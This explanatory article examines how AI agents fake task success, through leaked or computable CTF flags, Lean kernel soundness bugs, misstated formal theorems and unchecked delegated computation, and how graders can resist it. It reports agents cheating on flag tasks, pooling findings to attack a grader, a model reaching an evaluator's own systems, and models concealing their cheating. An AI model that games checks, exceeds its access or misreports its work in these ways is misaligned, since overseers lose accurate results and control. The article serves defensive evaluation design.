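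Hiding the solutions better might have prevented the attack if the agents wanted solutions, but if they wanted to understand the grader, they would still have had a reason to attack.

### The least protected copy

A secret string is weak proof of success if an agent can get it without completing the task. No guess at Cybench's flags succeeded, but CAISI found that agents had discovered one in a configuration file left readable by mistake. GPT-5 and o3 also solved a few tasks by finding flags or walkthroughs published after the original contests.

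| Way to get a flag | Example | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess it | Cybench, never successful | The task alone (level 1) |
| Remember it from training | A risk with flags that never change | The task alone (level 1) |
| Read a stray copy | Cybench's configuration file | Files in the test environment (level 3) |
| Compute it | ExploitGym | Knowledge of how the test makes flags (level 4) |
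| Look it up | Published Cybench solutions | The open network (level 5) |

The grader compares the same two strings in every row, but wider access makes success easier to fake because the agent can use the easiest route available. Making the flag longer helps only against guessing.

A key common to all runs is especially vulnerable when agents can share what they find. Suppose 1,200 agents search independently for the key, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding it. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and that agent can tell the others. If each run had an independent random flag, a leaked flag would help only with that run.

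*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that a security test must be more secure than the system the agent is supposed to attack, because otherwise the test can be easier to break. The paper suggests telling agents to cheat and treating the test as effectively secure if the agents still fail after spending, say, $10,000.

Such a budget roughly measures how hard the signal is to fake, but it could mislead if only one agent tries. In July, hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Cotra told Axios that relying only on better-secured test environments is a "losing battle" because agents keep getting more capable.

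### Fresh secrets

The obvious fix is to generate a new random flag for each run. Burket, Chapman and colleagues noted in *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* that traditional contests gave everyone the same problem and flag, and proposed generating problems automatically instead.

A newly generated flag can still be predictable. Wang and colleagues describe ExploitGym's flags as dynamically generated, yet the agents could compute them. CVE-Bench now generates its secrets when a test starts, using a configurable seed (a starting value for the calculation). This stops a model from repeating an old secret from its training data, but an agent that learns the seed may be able to recompute the new one. If a flag comes from the operating system's source of randomness instead, the designers have no such seed to configure, so they can't leave it at its default.

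The grader doesn't have to store the flag. It can keep only a *hash*, a short fingerprint that can confirm a submitted flag but can't practically be turned back into it. But the target system still needs the flag itself, even if the flag is truly random, so the designers have to assume that the intended flaw is the only way to get it. In ExploitGym, agents obtained 206 flags by other routes, which shows how risky that assumption is.

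### A record of where the flag came from

A grader can also check how the agent got the flag, as ExploitGym's designers intended. Like tool logs, the evidence for this has to come from outside the agent's control. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend monitoring the agent's commands and file access from outside its environment.

The agent's own account is a poor substitute. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on flag tasks. When asked afterward, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI reviews run records by hand before publishing results and knows of no successful cheating in the published results, but reviewers could have missed some.

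An outside record works only if it covers every route by which the flag could have reached the agent. A complete record of one run might show the agent submitting the right flag but not that another agent had supplied it through an unmonitored channel. The judge also has to recognize a staged attack. ExploitGym's judges were accurate on the runs that experts checked, but those runs don't show how the judges would do against agents working together to mislead them.

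Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest hiding *canaries*, random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. An agent that reproduces a canary has almost certainly read something it shouldn't have, since it could hardly have guessed the value. The absence of a canary is much weaker evidence of honesty, because the agent may have taken another route or recognized the trap and left the value out.

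### Removing impossible tasks

Removing impossible tasks would take away one strong reason to fake success. AISI had a similar problem when a configuration mistake made one of its tests impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert.

But designers often don't know which tasks are impossible. Not every ExploitGym task has a known working exploit, because exploits are so hard to write. Keeping only the tasks that someone has solved would make the test safer, but it would exclude some of the hardest tasks and create a set of solutions to protect. Tasks can also become impossible by accident, and OpenAI reports that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make this hard to prevent in large training runs.

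Solvable tasks would not completely remove the temptation either, since a task may still be too hard for a particular agent. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and as they reasoned for longer.

Another option is to let agents declare a task impossible, which reduced fake passes in ImpossibleBench. But in ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged the flaw unusable, and it solved only 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The grader would also need another way to check these declarations, because an agent that correctly finds a task impossible has no flag to submit.

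## Lean proofs: a result that anyone can recheck

A flag is no longer evidence once it leaks, but some completion signals don't depend on a secret because they contain everything needed to check the claim. The most developed example is the mathematical proof written for a computer to check, which AI systems now produce in large numbers.

### A factor as a witness

Suppose someone asks an agent whether 8,051 is prime, and the agent answers that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Finding these factors by trying one prime after another takes 23 divisions, but confirming them takes one multiplication. The pair is a *witness*, a finite object that anyone can check and that settles the claim. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, a computer can still do the multiplication almost instantly, but finding the factors may be infeasible.

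The factors of 8,051 prove that it isn't prime no matter who found them, even if the agent guessed, and publishing them doesn't weaken the proof. If the task was to produce the factors, an agent can't send the signal without completing the task, although it may have copied the answer.

### How Lean turns a proof into something checkable

Few mathematical claims have a witness as short as two factors. But a proof can itself be the witness if it spells out every step in a form that a computer can check. Several programs do this checking, and the most popular among mathematicians is Lean, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. This is the claim about 8,051 in Lean, with a proof:

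```
theorem has_factors : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

Everything between the first colon and `:=` is the statement that there exist (∃) two natural numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The second line is the proof. It supplies 83 and 97 and uses `decide` for the arithmetic. `decide` is one of Lean's *tactics*, small programs that fill in parts of a proof.

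Lean runs the tactics and writes the whole argument as a single object, the *proof term*. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks that each step of the proof term obeys the rules of the logic. These rules are like those that stop a programmer from putting text where a number belongs. Each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B, so the kernel allows it to be applied only to a proof of A. If the proof above gave 96 instead of 97, the product would be 7,968 and the kernel would reject the proof.

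A faulty tactic does little harm, because the kernel should reject a bad proof term wherever it came from. For the same reason, nobody has to trust the proof's author, who may be a stranger or an AI model with an incentive to cheat. The kernel's source code is public, but reading it doesn't help an agent fake a proof unless the kernel has a bug.

A checking procedure is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, or does so with at most a stated small probability. Lean is meant to meet the stricter standard of never accepting one, which requires both a consistent logic and a correct program. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when a certain extended set theory is, namely ordinary set theory plus an assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that the two systems prove exactly the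 same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who accepts the extended set theory therefore has little reason to worry about Lean's logic, and any flaw is more likely to be in the software.

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing such proofs. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Four days later, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that three of these papers have since been retracted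 because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code.

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can recheck a Lean proof of this size. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### How FrontierMath Erdős checks an agent's proof

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI agents on 68 open conjectures from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. For each one, the agent had to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them, and four other models settled none. Because the problems were open, the agents had no complete solution to copy.

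Lean's official guidance, *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. An honest author can rely on the check marks that Lean's editor shows beside a finished theorem. For a proof that may be malicious, the guidance recommends a program called Comparator, which Adamczewski and Bloom used.

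Comparator needs two files. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a trusted "Challenge" file contains the theorem's statement, and an untrusted "Solution" file contains the agent's proof. The full procedure has a separate defense against each of several kinds of cheating.

| Step | Cheating that it defeats |
| --- | --- |
| The agent works in one container and Comparator runs in another, with a clean copy of Lean; only the agent's source file crosses over | Altering Lean, its library or the statement |
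| Comparator compiles the agent's file in a sandbox and reaches its verdict outside it | Running code during compilation that changes the verdict |
| The proved statement must be identical to the trusted one | Proving a similar but easier theorem |
| Every definition that the statement uses must be identical too | Redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial |
| The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms | Assuming the result or leaving a gap |
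| The kernel checks the whole submission again from scratch | Adding steps that the kernel never saw |

The second step is necessary because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so a hostile file could attack the computer before the kernel checks any of the proof. The fifth step catches the simplest cheat, which is to write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean then continues as if the proof were there, but it records the gap as an extra axiom, a statement it accepts without proof.

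Neither container has network access. To pass without a proof, an agent would have to defeat the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for a signal to be accurate. Adamczewski and Bloom name the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox as parts of it. The hardware, the operating system and the trusted statement also belong to it.

As with KernelBench's shared grader, one kernel checks the proofs for all 68 conjectures. Fixing a bug in it therefore protects every task, though an undiscovered bug could expose them all.

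The procedure can miss real work, so a rejected proof is weaker evidence of failure than an accepted proof is of success. An agent may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, for example because the argument relies on standard results that nobody has added to Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

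### The kernel bugs of 2026

In December 2025, Jason Rute wrote in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that AI had rarely exploited quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look believable, but that this could become more common. The following summer, people working with AI models found several ways to make the kernel accept a proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that is never true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so each of these bugs could have allowed a "proof" of any theorem.

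Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel failed to check for leftover variables in one kind of definition. Lean 4.32.1 fixed this on July 22. According to *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in The Lean Language Reference, the attack worked only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already cheat in more direct ways, and the bug didn't affect people who used Comparator.

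The second bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture with no visible gaps. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported the bug as issue 14576. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, describes the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

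Types in Lean can take parameters. For example, "number" is the parameter in "list of numbers". When the definition of one type uses another type inside it, the kernel builds a temporary helper type. If a parameter didn't appear in any of the type's fields, it was left out of the helper, and the kernel never checked the expression in that position. An attacker could put a meaningless expression there and derive False from it. Lean's normal input route catches such expressions, so the attacker had to use code that sends definitions directly to the kernel. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report and released version 4.32.2 the same day (*Lean 4.32.2*, The Lean Language Reference, 2026). Unlike the first bug, this one could be exploited even against Comparator.

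Comparator can also run a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but a week-old version also accepted the Collatz "disproof" because an unrelated bug made it wrongly accept the expression that the official kernel skipped. Someone had reported and fixed the nanoda bug a week before the Lean report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

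The Lean developers then looked for more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with AI models and found several more, and the fixes came out over several releases. The table lists when each bug was first fixed and how the independent kernels handled it.

| Fault | First fix | Independent kernels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leftover variables in a definition | July 22 | Comparator was enough to block the attack |
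| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz "disproof") | July 28 | Current nanoda was immune, week-old nanoda was fooled, and lean4lean shared the bug |
| Further mistakes that Selsam found | August 10 | Nanoda caught all of them |
| Comparisons whose result depended on earlier comparisons | August 21 | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| Missing check on whether an expression is a proposition | August 21 | Nanoda was fooled too; lean4lean was probably immune |
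| Overflow of a counter in Lean's runtime software | August 21 | Kernels that don't use that software were immune |

Only some of the mistakes fixed on August 10 affected soundness. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), in The Lean Language Reference, marks one of them as able to get past Comparator when it runs without an outside kernel. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), in the same reference, presents the three faults in the last rows as its main soundness fixes on September 14, although *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) had already delivered the repairs in August. All three required deliberately constructed input. A mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger them by accident, but an agent rewarded for passing might look for them.

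One reported failure came from a mismatch between a Lean function's logical definition and its compiled version, not from a fault in the kernel. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a very short "proof" that the company built after finding the bug with GPT-5.6. The function cuts a piece out of a text. When the requested piece starts at an absurdly distant position, the logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The "proof" used both results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one.

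To use the compiled answer, the proof had to call `native_decide`, a tactic that accepts that answer instead of having the kernel compute it. Lean records this as an extra axiom, so Comparator's axiom check would have rejected the proof, although the editor showed the usual check marks. Developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself within five days. Both fixes are in Lean 4.34.0.

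### Whether a second kernel helps

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), written just after the Collatz incident, Paulson reported knowing of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Paulson compared using such a checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first one. The August bugs weaken this criticism, since nanoda rejected most of the new exploits. But nobody needed nanoda to discover those exploits, so they show only that it would have stopped most of them.

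A second kernel helps most when its bugs are unrelated to those of the first. If an attacker has an independent one-in-100 chance of finding a usable bug in each of two kernels, the chance of finding one in both is one in 10,000. Real kernels are less independent. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developer carried over that part of the official kernel's design, and nanoda accepted the same bogus proof about propositions as the official kernel. The Collatz "disproof" also shows that an attacker can combine two unrelated bugs, so the second kernel's protection depends on keeping both kernels up to date.

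People found all the faults in the table with AI assistance, though chance may have played a role in the Collatz case. Models that can write difficult proofs are apparently also good at finding errors in proof checkers. A kernel is therefore a weaker grader than its long record with human users suggests, at least until AI-assisted searches stop finding new faults.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

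Even a perfect kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A specification gap remains if people take that statement to mean something else.

Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone would discover this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean then accepts the proof.

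Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built such a case. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. This makes it possible to misstate the conjecture without new axioms or strange definitions. A statement that requires two primes *p* and *q* with (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0 requires only that their sum not exceed *n*, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even *n* from 6 upward. Karazoupis replaced exact equality with a truncated difference of this sort, and all six kernels on Comparator's website accepted the proof. In a check of 999,998 even numbers, the pair was a genuine solution only for 6.

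Comparator can't help here, because it compares the agent's statement with a trusted one, and Karazoupis's "trusted" statement was wrong. An agent that writes both the statement and the proof needs only level 2 access to produce a misleading signal, whereas an agent that has to prove someone else's statement must find a proof or a bug in the trusted base.

Sometimes the mismatch is plain to anyone who looks. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could be misled. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, reports a similar problem with the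 site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

Other statements are hard to check even for experts. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Buzzard considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. This view has some merit, because a random mistake in the list of building blocks would probably make the theorem false and impossible to prove. The evidence would be much weaker if an author had chosen the definitions to make the proof easy.

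Adamczewski and Bloom used human review. They took 50 of their 68 statements from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI system drafted the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, compared each with the original. Testing a statement on particular numbers can also catch errors. Karazoupis's version fails for 20, for example, because 3 + 3 isn't 20.

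Review can't fix a question that was ambiguous from the start. One Erdős problem asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. That share may never settle on a single value, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density, and the problem can reasonably be read as asking about any of the three. An earlier AI agent disproved the exact-density version and proved the upper-density version. The lower-density version is still open.

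Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a Lean check may give no confidence in the written proof it accompanies. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written one. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case.

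Their objection matters when readers treat the Lean version as a check on the paper's own reasoning. It has less force when the only question is whether the theorem is true, because if the formal statement is right, any proof that the kernel accepts will do, even one unrelated to the paper. The impossibility result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from checking one particular statement.

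### "A proof exists" and "no flaw exists"

People often want an agent to establish that something doesn't exist, such as a bug in a program. These claims have a different logical form from claims that something exists. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses this difference to compare OpenAI's mathematical proofs with the break-in at Hugging Face.

Let *R*(*a*, *w*) be any check that a computer can always finish, where *a* is a problem and *w* is a proposed answer. Two kinds of claim can then be made about *a*:

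- **Σ₁ (sigma-one):** ∃*w* *R*(*a*, *w*), which means that some *w* passes the check.
- **Π₁ (pi-one):** ∀*w* ¬*R*(*a*, *w*), which means that every *w* fails it.

If a Σ₁ claim is true, a single witness *w* that passes the check *R* is enough to prove it. "This statement has a Lean proof" is a Σ₁ claim, where *w* is the proof and *R* is the kernel's check. "This program can crash" is also Σ₁, and its witness is an input together with the number of steps after which the program crashes. "This program never crashes" is a Π₁ claim about every input and every number of steps, so a million passed tests still leave infinitely many cases unchecked.

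A theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936 rules out, in general, any kind of certificate that every safe program could carry. He showed that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If a program does stop, a completed run proves it. Suppose that every program that runs forever also had a certificate proving this, which a computer could check. We could then run any program while searching through all possible certificates. Either the program would stop or the search would find its certificate, so we could always decide whether a program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

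A more capable AI doesn't change this. Kang and Kim consider a system that proposes candidates, checks each one and gives up after a computable number of attempts. When it answers "yes", it is always right, because it has found a witness. But if no program can decide the question in general, the system wrongly answers "no" for infinitely many problems. If there were only finitely many such errors, someone could add a list of them to the system, and it would then decide the question. Better models find more of the existing witnesses within a given budget, but their failure to find one still doesn't prove that none exists.

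This is why an agent in ExploitGym could prove success with a working exploit but had no comparable evidence that a task was impossible. Similarly, failing to find a way to cheat a grader doesn't prove that none exists.

Benchmarks of open mathematical problems have a similar asymmetry. Some accept only a concrete object, such as a graph with certain properties, so the task is impossible if no such object exists. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the designers of one such benchmark estimate that 10–40% of its problems are impossible for this reason. *FrontierMath Erdős* reduces this risk by also accepting a proof of the negation, but a task may still be impossible because a statement may be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms.

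### What a proof of safety takes for granted

Despite Turing's theorem, people can still prove particular programs safe. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, just as simple algebra shows that the sum of two even numbers is always even. The proof itself is finite, so the kernel can check, as with any other proof, that the Π₁ claim follows from the axioms. Kang and Kim argue that such a proof moves the risk elsewhere rather than eliminating it. Much of it moves to the *model of the system*, the mathematical description that the proof is about.

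One example is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents built and proved properties of in Lean, as described on Gopinathan's blog, kirancodes.me. A later search still found two bugs. According to the post's conclusion, quoted in a Hacker News comment, both lay outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification did not rule out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the proofs assumed was correct. The proofs were valid, but their model left out some things the real program could do.

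The false Fermat proof had the same cause. A compiled text function behaved differently from its description in Lean's logic. The overflowing counter is another case, since a kernel can follow perfect rules and still give a wrong answer if its memory is corrupted.

The claim that a kernel never accepts a proof of False is a Π₁ claim, so a long history without known errors can't establish it. Lean's developers have therefore started proving it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean 4.35.0 came with four additional kernels in October 2026. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, in Lean and proved that it is consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking rules, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematical library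 in about 100 seconds, so the added safety takes little time.

The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so the argument is slightly circular. A bug in that kernel that let a false proof through could undermine the result, though other kernels can recheck it. The larger remaining doubt is about the compiler and runtime that con-leche relies on. To reduce it, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both would have the same bug.

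A single command in Lean 4.35.0 rechecks a proof with the official kernel and all four other kernels. The method doesn't yet scale to the largest AI-written developments, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. De Moura also wants to verify parts of the compiler, which would further reduce the code that has to be trusted. But that proof, too, would rely on a description of something beneath it, such as the operating system or the processor.

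## Delegated computation: cryptographic proof that a program was run

A Lean proof can show that a program works correctly on every input, but not that anyone has run it. Suppose a company pays an agent to run a computation that takes a week of computer time, and the agent returns a single number, 0.7314. Anyone can check the factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, but this number looks the same whether the agent computed it, estimated it or made it up. The company could repeat the computation, but that would mean doing the work it paid the agent to do. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have found ways to check such answers with much less work than it takes to produce them.

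### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

One of the oldest methods, from the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* is 1,000.

Suppose the company sends the agent two matrices, *A* and *B*, and the agent returns a matrix *C* that should equal *AB*. The company can check *C* without computing *AB*:

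1. It picks a random list *r* of *n* zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, which gives *A*(*Br*).
3. It multiplies *C* by *r*.
4. It rejects *C* if *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only *n*² multiplications, so the three products take 3 million when *n* is 1,000. A correct *C* always passes, and a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most 1/2. Let *D* = *AB* − *C* be the error matrix. A wrong *C* passes only if *Dr* is zero. But *D* then has at least one nonzero entry, say in column *j*, so switching the *j*th entry of *r* between 0 and 1 changes *Dr*. For any two lists that differ only in that entry, *C* therefore passes with at most one, which gives the bound of 1/2.

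For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the agent returns (18, 23) and (43, 50), the error matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 0).

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (18, 43) | Error found |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (23, 50) | Error found |
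| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |

A single round is weak, but the company can repeat it with new lists. After 20 rounds, a wrong matrix has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. When *n* is 1,000, the 20 rounds take 6 × 10⁷ multiplications, compared with 10⁹ for computing the product. When *n* is 100,000, they take less than a thousandth as many multiplications as computing the product.

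Choosing the entries of *r* from a million whole numbers instead of 0 and 1 gives the same assurance in one round, because at most one of the million values for the *j*th entry can make the check miss the error.

### An agent that knows the random numbers

The check depends on the agent not knowing *r* when it writes *C*. In the example, an agent that knew the company would use (1, 1) could pass the check without computing *AB*. It could compute *A*(*Br*) = (41, 93), put those two numbers in the first column of *C* and fill the rest with zeros. For *n* = 1,000, this forgery takes 2 million multiplications instead of a billion.

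The company should therefore pick *r* after it receives *C*, on a machine that the agent can't read. An agent that shares the machine (level 3 access) might read or replace the random numbers. Knowing the checker's source code (level 4) doesn't help the agent unless the numbers are predictable, as ExploitGym's flags were.

If agents submit a million wrong matrices during training, a check with a one-in-a-million error rate could let about one through, and training would reward it. Doubling the number of rounds to 40 reduces each wrong matrix's chance of passing to about one in a trillion.

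### Checking longer computations

*Interactive proofs*, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, extend this idea to a series of random questions. The agent, called the *prover*, makes a claim, and the company, called the *verifier*, asks questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, while a dishonest one almost always fails, however much computing power it has.

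The sumcheck protocol, a building block of many modern systems, shows how this works. Suppose the agent has to add up the values of *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy* when *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. The correct total is 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.

1. The agent claims 11 and sends the sum over *y* with *x* left open, which is 5*x* + 3.
2. The company checks that the values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 11 (3 + 8). It then picks a random *x*, say 7, for which 5*x* + 3 = 38.
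3. The agent sends the original formula with *x* = 7, which is 14 + 10*y*.
4. The company checks that the values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 add up to 38 (14 + 24). It then picks a random *y*, say 4, for which 14 + 10*y* = 54.
5. The company calculates *g*(7, 4) itself and gets 54, so it accepts.

An agent that claimed 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 6*x* + 3, which agrees with the true one only at *x* = 0. If the company picks 7, the agent has to defend another false number, 45 instead of 38. Unless one of the company's random picks happens to be a value where the false and true formulas agree, the agent's final number won't match the company's own calculation.

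The protocol saves no work in an example this small. But 30 variables have about a billion combinations, and the company still needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of the formula. Real systems calculate modulo a large prime, so each random choice has very many possible values. With a prime near 2⁶¹ and a formula like this one, the chance of accepting a false total after 30 rounds is below one in 10¹⁶.

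In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used sumchecks to delegate whole computations. They wrote a computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The agent's answer is a claim about the last layer. A sumcheck reduces it to a claim about the layer before, and further sumchecks continue back to the input, which the company has. The company's work grows with the size of the input and the number of layers, but only slightly with the width of each layer. The method therefore saves the most work on computations with many parallel steps, and much less on a long chain in which each step depends on the last.

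### Short proofs and what they assume

A live exchange of questions convinces only the company, because an outsider can't tell whether the agent knew the questions in advance. To make a proof that anyone can check later, the agent can derive the questions from a hash (a short fingerprint) of what it has already written. In Freivalds' check, *r* would come from the hash of *A*, *B* and *C*. The agent can't easily fit *C* to a known *r*, because any change to *C* also changes *r*.

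However, the agent can now try wrong matrices in private until one passes. With 20 rounds, that may take only about a million attempts, which a computer can make quickly. Designers of such proofs therefore often aim for 128 *bits of security*, meaning that a forger would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

Further techniques make these proofs much shorter than a record of the computation. For example, the agent can use a hash to fix a huge table of intermediate results and then reveal only a few randomly chosen entries. Many of these proofs are also *zero-knowledge*, meaning they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. An AI company can use such a proof to show that it ran a particular model without publishing the model.

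These proofs have a weaker kind of soundness than Freivalds' check. With fresh random numbers, his check gives a wrong answer only a small chance of passing, even if the agent has unlimited computing power. In a short-proof system, proofs of false claims generally exist, and the system is secure only if finding them takes too long. This weaker guarantee, called *computational soundness*, depends on a *hardness assumption*, the belief that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a practical amount of time.

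This difference matters for structural hardness because a more capable agent with the same access is no better at fooling Freivalds' check, but it might forge a short proof by finding a faster way to solve the underlying problem.

### The cost of proving a neural network's output

Agents are neural networks, so a customer might want proof that a provider ran the promised model and not a cheaper one. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs take little computation to check, and the main obstacle is the computation needed to make them.

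That overhead has fallen but is still high. The first and third rows of the table come from *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, and the second from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The last two come from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving steps in a language model's training. Tokens are the word fragments a model processes, and a forward pass is one run of the model over a text.

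| System | Parameters in the model | Time to make the proof | What the proof covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler by Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds | One token |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | The inference process |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One forward pass |
| zkLLMPoT | Just over 1 billion | 41–59 seconds | Supported operations in a 512-token pass |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds | The same |

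The systems cover different work, so the times aren't directly comparable, but they all have a large overhead. A 13-billion-parameter model needs roughly 13 trillion arithmetic operations for 512 tokens, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. The proof therefore takes at least a hundred times as long as the computation.

*DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take 18 days, plus 23 days for the *commitment*, which cryptographically fixes the model's weights. The estimate is probably far too high because it counts the time for both steps again for every token. The provider can reuse a commitment to the same weights, and once the answer is complete, a single pass can cover all its tokens, as in *zkLLMPoT*.

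Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic in these models, but checks like sumcheck make them relatively quick to prove. In the models with just over a billion parameters, proving most of the matrix products took only 4–6 seconds. Softmax, the step that turns raw attention scores into weights, took 56–64% of the proving time. This is a serious problem for agents because attention compares every token with every other, so a 100,000-token run has about 38,000 times as many pairs as a 512-token one. If the time to prove softmax grew in proportion, that step alone would take roughly two weeks, even for these small models.

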